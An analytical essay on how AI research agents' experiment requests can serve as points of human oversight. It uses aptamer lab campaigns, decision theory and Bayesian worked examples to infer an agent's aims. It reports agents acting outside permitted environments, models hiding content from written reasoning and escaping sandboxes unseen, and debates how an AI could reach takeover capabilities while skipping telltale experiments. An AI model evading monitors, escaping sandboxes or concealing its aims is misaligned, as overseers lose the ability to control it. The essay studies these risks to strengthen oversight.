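# Experiments as points of human oversight in research directed by AI

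## How an AI directs research, and where people can look in

A research agent is an AI system that chooses what to investigate, designs the tests and interprets the results. Such agents now work in chemistry, biology and AI research. They still depend on people for much of what they need, such as synthesised molecules, borrowed instruments and time on a computing cluster. An experiment request is an agent's proposal to run a test with equipment, materials or computing time that others control. A checkpoint is a moment when a person can inspect, question, change or refuse the request before anyone carries it out. Checkpoints matter for oversight because an agent can reason faster than people can read, but a request for a laboratory run usually has to go through a person.

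An order for DNA from 2026 is an example of such a request. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign (a series of experiments with one objective) at Google. AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. The main targets were thrombin, an enzyme that clots blood, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The campaign ran in three main rounds, and in each the agents designed a whole batch of experiments before seeing any results from it. For Round 3 they asked for 1,450 DNA sequences. At about $3 each for synthesis and reagents, the order would cost roughly $4,350, and results would take about ten days.

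Someone reading only the order would see 1,450 strings of letters, most about 85 letters long, all starting with the same 23 letters and ending with the same 22. A specialist might recognise a published thrombin-binding motif in a few, but the rest would give little hint of the target and no hint of the reason for the choice.

The agents' working record contains much more. In Round 2, the share of new myoglobin designs that bound their target had dropped from 10.2% to 3.7%, and in a cross-check only 19.1% of the binders were specific to the intended protein. An analyst agent traced the problem to G-quadruplexes, four-stranded folds that tend to form in DNA rich in the base guanine. These folds stick to almost anything. For Round 3, the agents therefore cut the loose form of this fold to 1.3% of the myoglobin designs and moved 72.3% of them to other shapes. Anyone who reads the Round 3 order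 alongside that diagnosis can see that it was testing whether other folds bind myoglobin without binding other proteins, and can tell what a good or bad result would mean. The result was good, with 33.5% of the new designs binding and specificity recovering to 72.4%.

Cutts and colleagues placed the synthesis orders as they came from the agents, without manual curation of individual sequences. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, relays Google's caution that the system is a research prototype and that scientists still have to review sequences, check plans and supervise the robots. Both statements can be true if staff reviewed the pool as a whole without curating individual sequences. Even so, the opportunity to review 1,450 items does not mean that anyone reviewed each one.

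### The research cycle and who controls it

Experimental research of this kind cycles through four steps, design, make, test and analyse, and each analysis informs the next design. In the aptamer campaign, the agents designed the strands and a commercial supplier made them. Google's researchers tested them at the bench. They mixed the pool with magnetic beads that carried the protein, washed off whatever didn't stick, and sequenced the rest. They then matched the readings to the list of designs and gave the raw counts to the agents. In Rounds 2 and 3, the agents analysed those counts, and nobody gave them a human interpretation of the data or a starting hypothesis.

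People handled the two middle steps, while the agents handled the first and last, where the purpose of an experiment is decided. The people at the bench could therefore have stopped any round but had no part in deciding its purpose.

The team turned down some of the agents' requests. The agents recommended adding potassium chloride to the binding solution, replacing its salts with lithium salts, and lengthening an incubation from two minutes to thirty. The team logged these recommendations but kept the laboratory conditions constant through all three rounds, so that it could measure what the agents learned about sequences against a fixed benchmark. It did this for scientific reasons rather than out of concern for safety, but people overseeing an AI would turn down its requests in the same way.

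The same four steps apply to a training run, an experiment in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a body of data, perhaps to find out whether a new training method produces a better model. The agent needs much less from others here, because it can design the comparison, write the code, assemble the data and read the logs by itself. It lacks only computing time. On a shared cluster, the request for that time is typically a short script with the number of processors, a time limit and the command to run. A scheduling program starts the job once processors are free and the account is within its quota, without a person having to read anything. People get involved when they set the quota or when a project needs more than its quota allows.

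Small computational experiments can escape even that. In the *AutoSci* (2026) system, the user supplies a research direction and a few relevant papers, and agents then generate ideas, check their novelty, design and run experiments, and write up the results. The computations for a case study in drug discovery ran on a single Nvidia RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. The owner of such a card in effect gives permission once for everything the agent later does with it.

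Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Working laboratories come close to this division of labour for whole campaigns, but less so for individual experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new materials. An agent there interprets results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. Overnight, however, the robots work alone, and each result feeds into the next experiment. The system alerts a sleeping graduate student to jammed racks, spilled samples and missing ingredients, but would not send an alert about an odd choice of experiment.

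### Agents at the instruments

People stayed involved in experiments partly because laboratory instruments were inconvenient to connect. The instruments come with separate programming interfaces, and specialists need weeks or months to get them to work together. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification meant to cut that work to hours or minutes. Its central part is a driver, software that translates simple commands ("read the temperature", "set the temperature") into the device's own commands. The driver also produces a reference file for agents, which lists what the device can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply.

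An agent can operate equipment through the standard step by step, or it can chain commands into a script that runs without further reasoning. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude did both. It first nudged a laser, checked through a camera where the beam had moved, and tried again. It then turned what it had learned into a program that aligns the laser with a single command. This is sensible engineering, but a person watching the commands now sees one where there used to be dozens. QuEra, a quantum computing company, let an agent develop a controller that returns its lasers to the exact frequency they need, and the controller succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help.

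The agents still sometimes need an expert's help. For example, researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide Claude to work out that foam in the samples, rather than a software bug, caused errors in a protein measurement.

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a post of October 16, 2026, presents the aptamer work alongside a laboratory control system named VERID. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that VERID keeps a digital twin of the robotic workbench, a running model of every plate, pipette tip and volume of liquid on it. Before the robot moves, the system copies the twin and runs the agent's commands on the copy. In one trial, an agent tried to lower eight pipettes, which span 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulation blocked the move, and the agent switched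 to seven.

Every block of commands has to pass this simulation, but the simulation is not a checkpoint for human oversight, because no person takes part and it tests only whether the robot can carry out the commands safely. It does not cover the agent's reasons for seeking the result. VERID has a human checkpoint in its supervised runs, where an operator must approve the script. That approval covers only the version that passed the simulation.

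A third trial had no supervisor. The agent had to work out the composition of four unlabelled dye mixtures with one 96-well plate, a capped supply of pipette tips and an overhead camera, and it could divide those supplies among its experiments as it chose. One agent used them over four cycles. People had approved the budget, but the agent had nobody to consult about how to use it. That is harmless with food colouring and water, which are probably also the cheapest materials for such a study, but the same arrangement would work just as well with other liquids, including hazardous ones.

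In other cases, the agent and the laboratory belong to different organisations. For example, OpenAI connected an agent to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

### Watching for experiments

The idea that people might detect a dangerous project by its experiments came up in an online debate about nanotechnology. The two participants disagreed about whether a superintelligent AI could design self-copying molecular machines with few or no laboratory trials. One thought it could not, because designing a new kind of molecular machinery requires measuring those particular molecules, and therefore repeated trial and feedback. This led to a proposal for a worldwide warning system covering the technologies that an AI takeover would seem to require, with people watching closely enough to notice any specific experiments. The other participant replied that a plan can have its experiments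 built in, so that the AI doesn't need to receive results between steps.

The proposal depends on the experiments being numerous and recognisable. The best-known case against that premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. On the book's website, *If Anyone Builds It*, the page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists six ways thinking can replace tests, speed them up or combine them. The left-hand column below paraphrases the list, and the right-hand column gives an inference about how each would affect the requests a reviewer sees.

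| Way to save time | Effect on experiment requests |
|---|---|
| Think harder, and find the answer in observations already at hand | No request |
| Find a test that is as reliable but faster | As many requests, with less time to consider each |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | More tests, probably under one approval |
| Run many complicated tests at once and untangle the data afterwards | One request in place of several, and a harder one to read |
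| Build a device that performs the experiments much faster | A request for the device, perhaps none for what it then runs |
| Take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is true | A request to build, none to test |

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their page about speed, in answer to people who expect slow experiments to hold back a fast-thinking AI. They grant that even a civilisation of brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, but they don't discuss oversight. If each request for an experiment is an occasion for review, the methods that shorten the wait also leave fewer chances for review, because the AI makes fewer requests. This can happen even if the AI isn't hiding anything, since a careful scientist on a tight budget would use most of the six methods.

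The inference assumes that someone would have reviewed the avoided request, which the aptamer orders show can't be taken for granted. It also assumes that the request can be avoided, which varies a great deal by field. Cutts and colleagues checked whether software could have replaced their third round for myoglobin, using 12 measures from nine prediction tools. Ten performed near or below chance. The other two had some predictive value, but they measure how stably and cleanly a strand folds and don't account for the protein. For aptamers in 2026, the agents therefore had to request experiments.

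### What a checkpoint needs

A request works as a checkpoint only under three conditions. First, the agent must be unable to run the test without asking. The aptamer campaign met this condition because people did the bench work. An agent with its own graphics card or an already approved budget does not meet it. If only software restricts the agent's access to the equipment, the condition is met only while those restrictions work. Such restrictions can fail. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents under evaluation had acted outside the environment they had permission to use the previous month.

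The request must also include information about the experiment's purpose. A bare list of sequences gives very little, and a cluster job script not much more. Scientific American reports that a scientist using Ginkgo's cloud laboratory submits an experiment, receives a cost estimate and decides whether to go ahead. Such an estimate can be made from the procedure and the quantities, without the reason for the experiment. Human biologists also leave their purpose unclear to one another. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists ambiguous protocol intent as a persistent problem in biological experiments, along with contamination and sample mix-ups. Asking the agent for its reasons helps to some extent. However, Cutts and colleagues caution that the rationales they print were intermediate hypotheses, which the agents often refined or dropped in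 later steps, so a reviewer may approve an experiment for reasons the agent has since abandoned.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to act on what the request shows. This requires the authority to refuse, which the Google team had when it kept the binding solution as it was, and enough knowledge to see what is wrong, as the Genentech researchers did with the foam. It also requires time. When a round takes ten days, a reviewer can carefully read an order and the analysis behind it. The A-Lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so its reviewers would have to either slow the laboratory down to review each experiment or approve whole campaigns at once.

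## What a request for an experiment reveals about its purpose

A laboratory test takes money and time, and it is usually worth running only if some possible result would change a decision. An agent that spends its budget sensibly therefore requests a test when the result could affect a decision it has to make. A reviewer can reason back from the test to the decision, and from the decision to the agent's aim.

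### What a result is worth

Suppose a seed company asks a research agent how to grow the best-tasting tomatoes in its greenhouses, and the agent has to recommend one of two watering schedules. Steady watering reliably gives fruit that tasters score 6 out of 10. A dry finish, with little water in the last weeks, gives a 9 if the variety tolerates drought and a 2 if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the variety tolerates drought, so the dry finish has an expected score of 5.5. Without more information, the agent should recommend steady watering.

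Now suppose the agent can first test a few plants for drought tolerance, and the test is perfectly reliable. Half the time it will find tolerance, and the agent will switch to the dry finish for a 9. Otherwise the agent will stay with steady watering for a 6. The average is 7.5, so the result is worth 1.5 points. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, the expected gain from knowing a test's result before acting, and define it as

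$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a, y)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a)$$

Here *a* is an action open to the agent, *y* is a possible result, and *u*, for utility, measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standard. 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the utility the agent can expect if it picks the best action after seeing the result, and the second is the utility it can expect if it has to pick now.

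*V* is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. It is zero if the same action would be best after every possible result. For example, a cheap leaf test might move the agent's estimate of drought tolerance from 50% to either 45% or 55%. The dry finish is better than steady watering only above 4/7, or about 57%, so the agent would recommend steady watering either way. The leaf test would therefore be worth nothing to this decision, even though it would teach the agent something about tomatoes. A better test, which moved the estimate to either 30% or 70%, would be worth 0.45 points.

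So when a sensible agent requests a test that takes substantial resources, the reviewer can infer that it is considering at least two actions, that some result would change which one it chooses, and that the difference matters enough to justify those resources. Suppose the greenhouse agent asks for a trial that measures the weight of the ripe fruit but not its taste. If weight has no bearing on taste, no result could change which schedule it should recommend. *V* is then zero under the stated aim, and the reviewer should ask what decision depends on the weight.

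There are innocent exceptions. A result may be useless for the next step but valuable later, in which case *a* has to stand for a whole plan. Laboratories also run calibrations and controls that they expect to confirm what everyone believes. And sometimes an agent wants the material or model an experiment produces more than the information. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Learning or doing?*, illustrate this with a person pressing on a door, who may be trying to open it or only checking whether it's locked. Research often produces both information and something usable. An order for DNA strands yields data and a tube of DNA, and a training run that compares two methods leaves behind a trained model. A reviewer who can't see what question a request would answer should check what materials or files it would leave behind.

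### The economics of buying information

Economists have worked on similar inferences about people. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, examined decisions that look like mistakes. A shopper who buys the more expensive of two equivalent insurance policies may be irrational, or may have judged that comparing them wasn't worth the effort. Their test identifies every pattern of mistakes that a person could make while acquiring information optimally.

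The test needs a well-controlled setting. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains that the researcher has to know the person's prior beliefs and each option's actual payoff, and then looks at how often the person chose each option at each payoff. The choices pass exactly when some cost of information would make them optimal. The same paper reports that Dean and Neligh later found laboratory participants' choices to be broadly consistent with optimal learning.

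A reviewer doesn't know a research agent's payoffs, which are what the reviewer wants to find out. But the reviewer can assume the stated aim and check whether any plausible cost of testing would explain what the agent tested, what it left untested and what it then did. If none would, the agent either has a different aim or is choosing badly, and Caplin and Dean's approach doesn't distinguish between the two.

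Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, considers an observer nearer to the reviewer's position, who knows how an agent ranks various experiments but not what it is choosing between or what it wants. The rankings reveal the points at which the agent would change its mind, such as the 57% in the greenhouse. If the agent puts no value on a test that would move its estimate to 45% or 55%, it must be planning the same action at both. If it prefers a test that would move the estimate to 35% or 65% to no test, its plan must change somewhere between those figures. Whitmeyer proves that a finite number of such comparisons can locate all the switching points, and so count the actions that could ever be best. A few further comparisons of how much more one experiment is worth than another also determine the agent's utility, except for any payoff it would receive whatever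 it did.

This is a strong result, but it identifies the actions only up to relabelling. An observer could learn that one of the agent's options becomes best once drought tolerance is more than 57% likely, and still not know whether that option is a watering schedule. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility without error, and it relies on comparisons among experiments chosen for the purpose, whereas a reviewer sees only the tests the agent asked for. A request gives some evidence of the preferences behind it, but a reviewer will usually have far too few requests to reconstruct those preferences this way.

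### Reading aims from actions

People make rougher inferences of this kind all the time. Cognitive scientists call working out a goal from actions "inverse planning". The observer assumes the other party acts sensibly, imagines what it would do under each possible goal, and favours the goal that best predicts what it did.

Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, tested whether people can tell what someone is trying to learn by watching what they do. They filmed 16 people shaking a closed box, once to judge how many coins were inside and once to judge the shape of an object. A hundred other people then watched the two clips of each player, without sound or visible faces, and said which clip showed which task. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The contents might have given the answer away, so in a later version the researchers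 secretly used the same 20 small cubes for both tasks. Accuracy fell to about 64%, still well above chance. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

The observers in most of these experiments had an advantage over a reviewer, because they knew that the player had one of only two questions in mind. They also had arms much like the player's. *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions* explicitly assumes this kind of similarity. In its model, the observer simulates possible actions from its own repertoire and compares them with what it sees, so both parties must share the same basic movements. A chemist who reads an agent's request and thinks "why would I order this?" does something similar. That should work as long as the agent does chemistry roughly as chemists do. If the agent has found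 a route that no chemist knows, the chemist may consider its real aim and rule it out, because a human with that aim would have ordered something else.

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) presents a method for inferring a decision-maker's priorities from the tests they order and the conclusions they reach. Its main illustration is medical diagnosis, where each test has a known reliability, a cost, and a risk that the patient develops complications before anyone reaches a diagnosis. The tests a doctor orders reflect how the doctor weighs these factors. For each possible set of priorities, the method calculates how probable the observed tests and diagnoses would be, then combines that with the prior probability of those priorities. It allows for imperfect choices by assuming that the doctor is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better option over a worse one.

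In one simulation, the researchers created 300 cases with an artificial decision-maker that treated a missed complicating illness as three times as serious as a false alarm. They then estimated those weights from its tests and diagnoses. They reported a spread of possible weights, because more than one set of priorities almost always fits the same behaviour. A reviewer would have a harder job, because the aptamer campaign had only three main rounds of requests. The reviewer would also have to guess the reliability of each test and the decision-maker's starting beliefs, which the simulation supplied.

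### A worked example

A reviewer who has seen only one request can still compare two explanations for it. Suppose the tomato company wants flavour, but the reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is instead working towards the heaviest crop, perhaps because its training rewarded yield. The agent asks for the trial that measures the fruit's weight but not its flavour. The reviewer judges that an agent pursuing weight would ask for this trial with probability 0.60, and an agent pursuing flavour with probability 0.02.

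Imagine 10,000 agents in this position. A hundred are pursuing weight, and 60 of them ask for the trial. The other 9,900 are pursuing flavour, and 198 of them ask. That makes 258 requests, of which 60, or about 23%, come from agents pursuing weight. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$P(\text{weight} \mid \text{request}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.23$$

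Now suppose the agent asks for a soil analysis instead. Nutrients affect both weight and flavour, so the reviewer puts the probability of this request at 0.60 for an agent pursuing weight and 0.50 for one pursuing flavour. Then 60 requests come from agents pursuing weight and 4,950 from agents pursuing flavour, and the reviewer's estimate that the agent is pursuing weight rises from 1% to only about 1.2%. An agent pursuing weight is as likely to request the soil analysis as the weighing trial, but an agent pursuing flavour is much more likely to request the soil analysis. The weighing trial is therefore 30 times as likely under the unintended aim as under the stated one, while the soil analysis is only 1.2 times as likely.

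The reviewer's starting estimate matters a great deal too:

| Chance of the unintended aim before the request | After the weighing trial | After the soil analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 61% | 5.9% |

Two reviewers who agree entirely about tomatoes could therefore reach different verdicts because one trusts the agent more. The same happens when people judge one another. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) says that people infer intentions from both observed movements and prior expectations.

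The 0.02 is probably the hardest number to estimate, because it requires knowing how often a well-meaning agent asks for something peculiar. If the right figure were 0.05, the 23% would drop to 11%. Any of these estimates would justify asking the agent a question before approving the trial, since that takes very little effort, but none would justify concluding that the agent has the wrong aim.

Weak evidence can add up over a campaign. Ten requests, each 1.2 times as likely under the unintended aim as under the intended one, would together raise the probability of the unintended aim from 1% to about 5.9%. This holds only if each request is independent evidence. An agent that wants soil analyses for ten greenhouses will order all ten whatever its aim, so the reviewer should count them as one piece of evidence.

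The absence of a request is also evidence. An agent pursuing flavour should ask for some tomatoes to be tasted. Suppose that by the middle of the campaign it would have asked for a tasting with probability 0.90, and an agent pursuing weight, the unintended aim, with probability 0.20. If no request has arrived by then, that absence is eight times as likely under the unintended aim, and the probability that the agent is pursuing weight rises from 1% to about 7.5%. The inference is weaker if the agent could have predicted the taste from existing data and so had no need to ask.

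### Does a dangerous project need telltale data?

The worked example holds only if some tests are much more useful for one aim than for another. In the online debate about nanotechnology, a sceptic of rapid AI takeover argued that dangerous projects would need such tests, replying to the objection that an AI could run its experiments in secret or disguise them as acceptable work. The sceptic conceded that this might be possible in the long run, particularly if people want the AI to solve complex problems. In the nearer term, however, the sceptic argued that most of what the AI had to learn would be extremely specific to nanomachines, and that it couldn't get that data from unrelated experiments.

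The sceptic argues that engineers get complicated things right the first time by using well-studied parts that behave predictably. A good engineer can design a circuit board that works as soon as someone assembles it, because its chips are parts of this kind. Engineers have no such parts for nanomachines.

The reply is that a lot of basic data serves many purposes. Others in the debate pointed out that many experimental results are already public, and that designers who understand a set of building blocks can combine them without going back to the underlying physics each time. They also cited protein folding, which sceptics had thought too intricate to predict until software learned to predict it from a database of known protein structures. Biologists had measured those structures over decades for their own separate reasons, so a reviewer of any one measurement could not have foreseen the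 folding software.

The aptamer campaign gives some support to both sides. The agents needed measurements of particular strands with a particular protein, which fits the specificity argument. But the campaign also produced data showing which folded shapes stick to almost anything, which would help anyone designing DNA binders for any purpose.

How much a request reveals about its purpose depends on how far the project has got. Early on, researchers measure general properties, and their requests resemble the soil analysis. Later they test particular parts together and try to find out why a prototype failed, with requests that are more like the weighing trial. So the specificity argument is reasonably convincing about the late stages of a project that needs new kinds of components. It gives much less reason to expect early warning, and less still when a project can combine components other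 people have already studied.

A reviewer may also be able to identify the technology an agent is working on without knowing the agent's aim. If a company had asked its agent to develop nanomachines for medicine, the reviewer would expect requests for data on nanomachines. An agent with some other use in mind would make many of the same requests, so they would be about as likely under either explanation. Requests for specific data reveal an unintended project most clearly when the agent has no legitimate reason to work with that technology.

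### Odd requests and honest mistakes

An odd request may also come from an agent that has the right aim but a bad plan. In the worked example, the 0.02 covers every reason why an agent pursuing flavour might ask for the weighing trial, including mistakes such as a false belief that heavier tomatoes taste better. Suppose that mistakes account for three-quarters of those requests. After the request, there is about a 58% chance that the agent is pursuing flavour and has made a mistake, a 23% chance that it is pursuing weight, and a 19% chance that it is pursuing flavour and has a good reason for the request that the reviewer hasn't thought of. A mistake is still the most likely explanation, even though the request has made the unintended aim more than twenty times as probable.

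Poor performance doesn't necessarily hide a purpose. In a harder version of the box-shaking game, only 4 of the 18 players got both answers right, but Croom and colleagues found that observers could still tell 66% of the time what players were trying to learn. They could do so even for players who got both answers wrong, because those players still went about the task in a recognisable way. When a research agent designs a test badly, reviewers are more at risk of inferring a hidden purpose than of failing to recognise its actual purpose.

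AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, though it calls for monitors to detect all three. A reviewer might refuse the weighing trial whatever the cause, but should then ask for a corrected plan if the agent made a mistake, or check everything else the agent has done if it had an unintended aim.

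One way to separate the two is to supply the missing fact. If the agent believed that heavy tomatoes taste better, evidence that they don't should make it lose interest in the trial. An agent that wants the weights for their own sake has a reason to come back with a new justification. This test isn't conclusive, since a capable agent with that aim might drop the request and get the data elsewhere, and an honest agent might be stubborn. Another way is to look at several odd requests together. Careless errors should scatter, so if every odd request would also help to grow heavier tomatoes, carelessness is a poor explanation. A single persistent misconception could still explain the pattern, because it would also push the errors in one direction.

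### When written reasoning becomes less dependable

Reading the agent's reasoning would be a simpler way to learn an experiment's purpose, but it is becoming less reliable. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model read it for signs of trouble. In December 2026 the UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had anticipated.

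The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) summarises the institute's main findings. Models can now solve much harder problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

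If an agent can do much of its thinking without writing it down, a reviewer has to rely less on the reasons it gives and more on what it asks for. A request is harder to fake than an explanation. The greenhouse agent can write anything about flavour, but to get the tomatoes' weights it has to ask someone to weigh them. The reviewer can then compare what the trial would measure with what the stated purpose requires, without having to trust the agent's explanation.

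Actions are not fully reliable evidence either. The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. ifeng Tech reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs.

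The sandbox monitor did catch almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Laboratory requests may resemble these more closely, because an agent has to specify materials and measurements and then wait for people to do the work. But a reviewer of experiments often has to judge the purpose of a permitted act, rather than detect a forbidden one as the monitor did.

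## Reaching results without running the experiment

An agent has no reason to request a test if it can already predict the result well enough. Experiment avoidance means reaching a result by reasoning, simulation or existing data where researchers would normally run a new test. The agent need not be trying to hide anything, but its overseers may first see a finished design, having received none of the test requests that would have shown where the work was heading.

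### How a test becomes unnecessary

Sometimes the answer is already in data that someone collected for another purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, use general relativity as their example. During the eclipse of 29 May 1919, astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun and found that its gravity bent their light as Einstein's theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need the photographs, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave Einstein little credit for this because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard discounting older observations as a guard against human bias and cheating, and think a better reasoner could do without it.

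The same history shows how reasoning can go wrong. Einstein predicted the bending of starlight twice by reasoning alone. His 1911 figure, from before he had finished the theory, was half his 1915 figure, and the eclipse photographs favoured the later one. The 1915 theory deserved more trust even before the eclipse because it matched Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit.

Simulation can also replace a test. For example, software can learn to control a robot partly or entirely in a simulated world. But a simulator's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it, so somebody has usually already run the relevant experiments.

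General knowledge of a field can be enough to suggest a result. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5, working with Ginkgo's robots, designed recipes for making proteins in a tube using the contents of broken-open cells. Before it had internet access, and without running a test of its own, GPT-5 proposed replacing expensive nucleotides called NTPs with cheaper ones called NMPs. A laboratory led by Michael Jewett had already made the same swap central to the low-cost recipe that GPT-5 was trying to beat. The model may have worked this out from chemistry or drawn on related work in its training data.

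Finally, a designer can build from parts that others have already tested, as engineers do with circuit boards. This works as long as the parts don't affect one another in untested ways.

### The price of asking

Whether an agent should skip a test depends on how sure it is and on how much trouble the test would be. Suppose a plan pays 100 if some assumption holds and loses 100 if it doesn't, while doing nothing pays 0. The agent thinks the assumption holds with probability *p*, which is above one half. If it acts without testing, it can expect 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. If it runs a perfect test first, it will go ahead only when the assumption holds, and can expect 100*p*. The value of the test is the difference:

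$$100p - (200p - 100) = 100(1 - p)$$

In other words, the test prevents a loss of 100, and the chance that the agent needs this protection is 1 − *p*.

Now suppose that the agent loses 5 by making the request, through fees, delay and effort. It should ask only while 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 5, which means only while *p* is below 0.95. If slow review raises the loss to 15, it should ask only while *p* is below 0.85.

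| Agent's confidence | Value of the test | Does it ask at a cost of 5? | Does it ask at a cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 0.97 | 3 | No | No |

The people in charge may have slowed the review to make it more thorough. But an agent that is 90% sure a plan will work now acts without a test or a review, and one in ten such plans fails. Burdensome reviews can therefore lead even a well-meaning agent to avoid them.

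Slow review also makes the agent drop more unlikely ideas without testing them. When *p* is below one half, the agent acts on an idea only if a test supports it, and the test is worth 100*p*. At a cost of 5 the agent tests any idea with at least a 5% chance of working, and at a cost of 15 it needs at least a 15% chance. Dropping an unlikely idea is safe, but acting on a likely one without a test may not be, and a reviewer can't easily tell which happened because neither produces a request.

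Agents also make fewer requests when thinking takes little time or compute. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.80 would request a test at either price, but if an hour of simulation raises its estimate to 0.96, it no longer makes the request. That is efficient if the simulation is right. If the true probability is still 0.80, acting without a test yields 60 on average, while testing first at a cost of 5 would have yielded 75.

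Even a well-calibrated agent may ask to run tests too rarely if it counts only its own losses. Suppose a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, mostly to other people, and a test would cause a loss of 5. The test is then worth running until the agent's confidence *p* reaches 0.995. The agent's calculation also omits what reviewers learn about its purpose from each request. Making requests quicker and easier is one way to get more of them.

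### Two designs in 1945

The United States built two kinds of atomic bomb during the Second World War and tested only one before using it. The gun-type bomb, which used uranium, was the simpler design, and its designers had tested components and were confident that the whole would work. Enriched uranium was also scarce, and a full test would have used up enough for a weapon. The first gun-type bomb to explode destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The implosion bomb, which used plutonium, depended on much less familiar engineering, so scientists detonated one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, before the United States dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August.

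Both decisions fit the calculation above, since the designers were highly confident in the uranium design and testing it would have used up scarce uranium. Someone watching only for nuclear explosions would have had 24 days' warning of the design used at Nagasaki and none of the one used at Hiroshima. But the uranium came from enormous factories that took years to build and run, and someone watching those would have had much earlier warning. A project that skips its final test may still need materials that people can monitor or withhold.

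### The dispute over new machinery

In the online debate about nanotechnology, the sceptic mainly argued that entirely new machinery needs new experiments. A very intelligent AI might learn more than people do from the same data, but it would still need data. The sceptic thought that nobody yet knows enough to design a non-biological, self-copying molecular machine that works at the first attempt. Such a project would need good laboratories, carefully specified experiments, and prototypes with detailed reports of how they failed. People who control the laboratories could therefore delay it by years. The sceptic expected this to remain true for at least several years, but thought more automated factories, better robots and further research might change it over decades.

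One objection is that physicists already know the laws governing atoms, so an AI could simulate everything. The sceptic answered that the exact equations are far too hard to solve for large systems, and that engineers often use models fitted to experiments instead. Another participant thought this too pessimistic. Density functional theory, for instance, works with the overall density of electrons rather than following each electron, and gives fairly accurate results in far less time. Researchers can check such a method against one that needs more computation, prove limits on its error, or compare its results with published measurements such as the heating curve of water.

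From the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to go from simulation to machinery, hoping to build diamond structures by placing carbon atoms with an extremely fine tip. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed to leave its pair of carbon atoms on the surface four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham then tried to work with real diamond. After ten months the team had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface, and it switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare. The simulations did not cover whether anyone could see the diamond well enough to tell if a placement had worked.

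Yudkowsky replied to the sceptic that such arguments have a poor record. In 2008, he said, people told him that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He had claimed only that it could handle proteins chosen for being easy to predict. Ordinary machine learning has since gone further than that, which the sceptic's style of argument would also have ruled out. His point about choosing easy cases matters because a designer, unlike a biologist studying natural proteins, can use only the ones whose behaviour is predictable.

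The protein example is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what an AI could never work out. It is much weaker evidence that an AI can do without data, because the folding software relied on decades of measurements, and nobody has a comparable collection for a new kind of molecular machine. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell us much of what the protein does. The two sides disagree most about how far existing data can be applied to something new, which probably varies by design.

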